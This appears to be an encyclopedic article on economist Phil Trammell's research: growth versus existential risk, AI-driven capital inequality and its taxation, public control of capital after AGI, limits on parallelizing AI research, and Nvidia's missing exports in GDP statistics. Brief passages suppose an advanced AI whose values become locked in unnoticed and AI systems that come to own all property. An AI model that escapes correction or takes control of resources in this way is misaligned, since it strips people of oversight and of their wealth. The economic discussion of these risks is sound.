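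Faster technological growth can also be harmful if safety improves over time independently of it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard equals the level of technology divided by the square of elapsed time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, humanity may survive, but if it grows in proportion to time to the power 1.5, catastrophe is certain. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that introduced his draft, raised a similar concern about AI, arguing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, slower growth gives safety researchers more time.

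Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that the model assumes a well-coordinated planner. In reality, rival governments and companies set safety policy, and each bears the burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit. Trammell had noticed this gap early and, in the same forum discussion, suggested comparing faster growth with better international coordination, in which countries would set safety spending through a global plan instead of separately.

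The 2024 paper includes no such comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, and in a footnote they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal. They maintain that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They therefore accept Shulman's premise but don't show how much damage poor coordination does. Wealth might still increase safety spending when governments spend too little, and spending less time at dangerous levels of technology can help even without a planner, provided the world eventually becomes safe. But competition could prevent greater wealth from improving safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing AI companies and find that giving each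 company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster when it arrives.

There may also be no time for wealth to change policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is dangerous, so nobody takes the precautions that the Kuznets curve depends on.

*AI acceleration* used the 2024 paper to support the view that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The paper does not go that far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by making regulation severe sooner. They also note that speeding up protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may be safer than speeding up everything.

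In the version of 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead ask which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk, but beyond it people must choose between the two. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite because running more experiments at once may be disproportionately dangerous. Without a reliable estimate of the safest rate, a government cannot use the result to judge whether AI is now advancing too fast or too slowly.

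Two months before that version appeared, Trammell raised another doubt on the Epoch AI podcast. The link between wealth and safety depends on people becoming satiated as they consume more, but new goods can make further consumption more attractive. Economists tend to miss this when they treat real GDP as a single quantity. Trammell imagined an economy whose only good is horses. Going from five horses to ten doubles its real GDP, and enough horses can raise that GDP above any given number. But its people might still prefer the life of a middle-class American to any number of horses.

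If AI mainly supplies more of what people already have, they may become satiated and spend more on safety, just as societies have spent more on medicine as they have grown richer. If it instead offers immortality pills or devices that produce intense pleasure, people might accept a higher risk of disaster to get them sooner. Trammell thinks new goods have not generally had this effect, and hopes they won't in future. But he said he had been "led astray" by relying too heavily on models in which AI can only speed up or slow down progress along a fixed path.

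## The inequality essay with Dwarkesh Patel and research at Epoch AI

Trammell and Korinek expected full automation to shift most income from workers to the owners of capital. On 29 December 2025, Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about who those owners would be. They argued that full automation would let inequality grow without limit unless governments redistributed capital on a global scale. Economists and AI commentators replied within days, and Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *AI and the Human Condition* described the essay as widely discussed.

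### Piketty's thesis and the past

The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock, such as a war or a spendthrift heir, interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income. They also earn higher returns on their savings, because a large fund can hire better managers and buy into more kinds of investment. Piketty pointed to American university endowments, which earned high returns from 1980 to 2010, with the largest earning the most.

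Trammell and Patel accept both observations, but deny that these could cause a spiral while machines needed workers. Capital and labor were gross complements then, so accumulating capital reduced its owners' share of income. They compare these owners to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. Anyone who digs a new well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the supply grows. If doubling the number of wells cuts the price by 60 percent, for example, the owners' combined income drops by a fifth.

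Most of the evidence supports their view. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. If machines could already produce without workers, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

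Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labor were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite a 2014 paper by Rognlie, who found that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

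### How full automation could widen inequality

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" in a weaker sense than the words suggest. They clarified in January 2026 that people might still work under full automation, even for very high wages. The term requires only that capital be abundant and that machines be able to make every product or a close substitute for it. Capital and labor would then be gross substitutes, and capital owners' share of income would rise toward 100 percent as the number of machines grew.

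Inequality would at first depend on who owned what. Economists often measure it by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and all capital earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75.

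Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to rise. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house in Kansas City is no use for making robots or computers. The land under it is not worth much either, since the price of the median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares should gain more from automation, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for public stock at well over 0.9.

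If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If some people saved more than others, the Gini coefficient would keep rising. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year, and one reinvests 90 percent of its income while the other reinvests half, the first will be about 33 times richer after 50 years. In today's economy, heavy saving lowers returns and raises wages, which helps people who own little, but it would no longer do so after full automation.

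The best returns may also move out of most people's reach. Private companies, whose shares ordinary investors mostly cannot buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology and less in its equipment. Outsiders struggle to judge what a secret technology is worth, so large investors who can investigate privately will pay more for the company than the public would. Founders and early employees can still become rich without inheriting much, but that route closes once AI systems that already have owners start the companies instead.

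Trammell was less worried about private markets six months later. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 interview, he said that private companies still made up well under 20 percent of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. He guessed that investing in the economy as a whole would become easier.

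Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, by importing equipment and methods that made underused workers more productive. Once production no longer needed workers, a country's relative income would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Natural resources could help a few countries, but they earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the developing world's resources. In June, Trammell advised poor countries to start investing in the world economy now, through a national fund or by subsidizing their citizens' investments. He ranked this above retraining workers but recommended doing both in case advanced AI is slow to arrive.

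In the very long run, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to belong to people and institutions that start out rich, save patiently, bind their heirs to do the same and take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, determines that amount. For repeated even-money bets on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a Kelly investor stakes 20 percent of their wealth on heads each time, and the wealth typically grows by 2 percent a round. Someone who stakes half typically loses about 3 percent a round, although every bet is favorable.

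Trammell had recommended similar patience to philanthropists, and the essay predicts that charitable trusts committed to spending slowly will receive a growing share of income. The US rule that foundations pay out 5 percent a year would hardly restrain them if their investments earned many times that.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In one respect this would be easier than redistribution today, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

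But owners can escape a national tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this will happen within a year. Robot factories could also operate in empty regions, at sea or in space. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries could no longer punish it without doing too much harm to themselves.

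Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth, and by more than it does today, because growth would come from reinvested income. Taxing land and minerals would not slow growth in this way, but it could not raise more than those resources earn. They consider large inheritances a better target. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it does less to discourage saving.

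Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the one for foundations, so that heavy savers' fortunes cannot outgrow everyone else's. Trammell had criticized minimum payouts for charitable funds because they stop a fortune from compounding, which is why he and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals.

Tom Holden objected that a government could tax consumption instead of capital. In notes added to the essay, Trammell and Patel agreed that this could equalize incomes after tax. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. But it would still let ownership become concentrated, so the case for taxing capital rests mainly on their view that ownership gives people political power.

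### Albrecht's and Mowshowitz's criticisms

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found it plausible that AI would raise the capital share but doubted that the share would approach 100 percent. If workers keep some value, capital income can dwarf wages only if capital accumulates forever, and people add to it only while it pays. Let R be the yearly return on another dollar of capital when capital is already extremely abundant, δ the fraction of its value that capital loses each year, and ρ the return savers need before they will put off consumption. Accumulation continues forever only if

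R > δ + ρ.

AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also require a 3 percent return, capital can keep accumulating forever only if it always earns more than 33 percent a year. Otherwise accumulation stops at some point, perhaps when capital's share of income is 70 or 80 percent.

The 33 percent figure probably overstates the obstacle. A chip becomes obsolete because the same money now buys a better one, so an investor who replaces it ends up with more computing power. Trammell made a related point in the June interview, when he criticized models that ignore how fast the price of robots could fall relative to the price of consumer goods. Even with a capital share of 80 percent, people's incomes would depend mainly on what they owned.

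Albrecht also argued that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax on capital income means investments must earn 8 percent before tax. A factory that would have earned 6 percent never gets built, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it. He expected the damage during a transition, perhaps lasting decades, in which labor still mattered.

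Trammell and Patel answer only part of this with their admission about growth, since they do not discuss wages during such a transition. But a government could pay the revenue to workers, who would be more likely to gain overall if wages made up a smaller share of their income.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputed those he thought Trammell and Patel had left unstated: that humans will keep their capital and control over it, and that property rights will survive the arrival of machines far more capable than people. If AI systems can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to earn the best returns and end up with everything. If they cannot, he thinks they will find it very difficult to do business. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

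Trammell and Patel had said that they were only exploring what follows if Piketty's model holds in an economy driven by capital. That makes their reasoning easier to defend, but leaves open how far it applies to the real future. They did defend one contested premise, that people could keep democratic control after their labor lost its value. They suggested that political power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread that ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer viruses. One reader replied that viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. Mowshowitz likewise expected humans to lose their military as well as their economic importance.

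Mowshowitz also denied that inequality is bad in itself, and said he would happily let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and did not age. By his account, Patel replied to readers who held this view that inequality on that scale would be hard to justify even if everyone else could have $10 million a year. But Mowshowitz accepted that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth brings power, which is close to Trammell and Patel's reason for wanting to spread capital widely.

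### Whether people will still pay for human work

In the June interview, Trammell is unsure whether the capital share will rise at all. The other guest, Alex Imas, is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. Imas thinks people may keep paying for services they value partly because a human provides them. A patient might be happy for machines to do the paperwork and the tests, but pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis. In an experiment he described, people offered much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print did not change.

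Trammell agreed that this could keep labor's share high if people quickly had enough of everything else. If doubling the number of machine-made goods cuts the value of each by more than half, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and have more left for human services. Computing has followed this pattern so far. Patel cited Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

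New kinds of goods could have the opposite effect. Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. Someone who knew only horses, yogurt and yurts might have expected people to get enough of these and spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen with AI, but said "it could go either way". The essay had avoided this uncertainty by defining full automation to require that consumers accept machine-made alternatives.

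Differences in how much people save could also decide the outcome. People who never tire of what machines make have more reason to save, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and do most of the spending.

Trammell measures capital's contribution to a good across the whole supply chain, using what he calls a network-adjusted capital share. Suppose a factory without workers sells a device for $100. Its owners keep $40 and spend the other $60 on parts and replacement robots. If $50 of that $60 ends up as wages somewhere among the suppliers, the capital share is 100 percent in the factory but only 50 percent along the whole chain. In the United States, the adjusted share for computers and electronics has been stable at around 50 percent, so people still do much of the work behind even highly automated products. Trammell expects the adjusted share to reach 100 percent for some goods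 eventually, and regards that as a different kind of automation from any so far.

### Who should control the capital

The essay dealt mainly with how to raise money for redistribution. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) set that question aside and compared ways of distributing the money. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) includes robots that can do physical work. Anson Ho is a researcher at Epoch AI, and the author note describes Trammell as Epoch's head of economics.

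They order the proposals by how much control citizens would have over the machines. Relying on the generosity of the rich would give citizens none. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would leave them only their influence as voters. A sovereign wealth fund would make the state a shareholder, able to vote on company policy and collect dividends even after a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens would own the shares themselves. The proposal that gives citizens the most control would also give each of them a kill switch for particular machines, which they could use much as workers now use strikes.

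People who want more than cash payments worry that a state might stop supporting citizens whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho find this too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. The state also wouldn't necessarily have to hand out capital, since people could buy shares with their cash. But many might save too little, and each buyer would overlook how everyone else benefits when ownership, and therefore political power, is widely spread. A public fund might earn better returns than small savers, although that advantage would shrink if Trammell is right that investing will become easier.

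Trammell and Ho do not choose among the proposals. Most of these proposals, including universal basic capital, would still depend on a state to enforce people's rights, so they do not remove Mowshowitz's doubts about property.

### Splitting research among millions of AI workers

Trammell and Korinek's survey had raised the prospect of millions of virtual researchers running on existing chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell asked how much so many researchers could speed up progress. A second identical factory doubles the output of robots, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, yet still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no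 number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before they knew what to try next.

In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current "parallelization technology" can divide up and coordinate. Such technology includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that organizes teams of AI agents. The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves.

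For example, suppose each doubling in the quality of AI algorithms lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips but makes further research 1.4 times as hard. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers who can usefully work doubles the speed of progress, and that the first doubling in quality takes a year. If coordination doesn't limit how many can usefully work, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and quality becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. If coordination already limits the number, and each doubling in quality raises that limit by a factor of only 1.6, quality becomes infinite after eight years. If the factor is 1.4, every doubling takes a year and progress never accelerates.

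AI research cannot all happen at once, partly because some experiments must run one after another, a constraint Trammell also studies at Stanford. Faster chips would shorten these experiments, but more chips would not. Researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems may coordinate much better than people, since copies can share code and begin with the same knowledge. But copies also tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

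*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a decade of AI research could bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual pace. It credits Trammell with raising an earlier form of the problem, which is that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first, so that each additional researcher helps less.

Other recent models still produce explosive growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and two other economists, including Korinek, simulated full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Trammell's limit, however, could remain even after AI had taken over every task.

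Trammell thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he objects to predicting its timing without knowing how quickly coordination can improve, which hardly anyone has studied. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to make training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

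### Nvidia and US GDP

In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Juniewicz, Carey et al., 2026), Trammell and three colleagues found one reason why AI has had so little visible effect on national statistics. In their example, the American chip designer Nvidia pays foreign companies $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a company that builds it into a server. An American data center then buys the server for $50,000. Statisticians count the $50,000 as domestic spending and subtract it as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. They should also add $30,000 as an export for Nvidia's contribution, but they have no record of this export because the chip is sold abroad and nobody pays separately for the design.

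Juniewicz and colleagues checked every category of exports in which the money might have appeared, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, confirmed their account. Using Nvidia's American operating profits as a proxy for the missing value, they estimated that official figures had understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. The latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost two percentage points by the end of 2028. The correction covers one company's income from designing chips, so it is little evidence of whether AI is making the rest of the economy more productive. International guidelines already recommend counting such sales as exports, but the bureau took five years to implement the previous revision.
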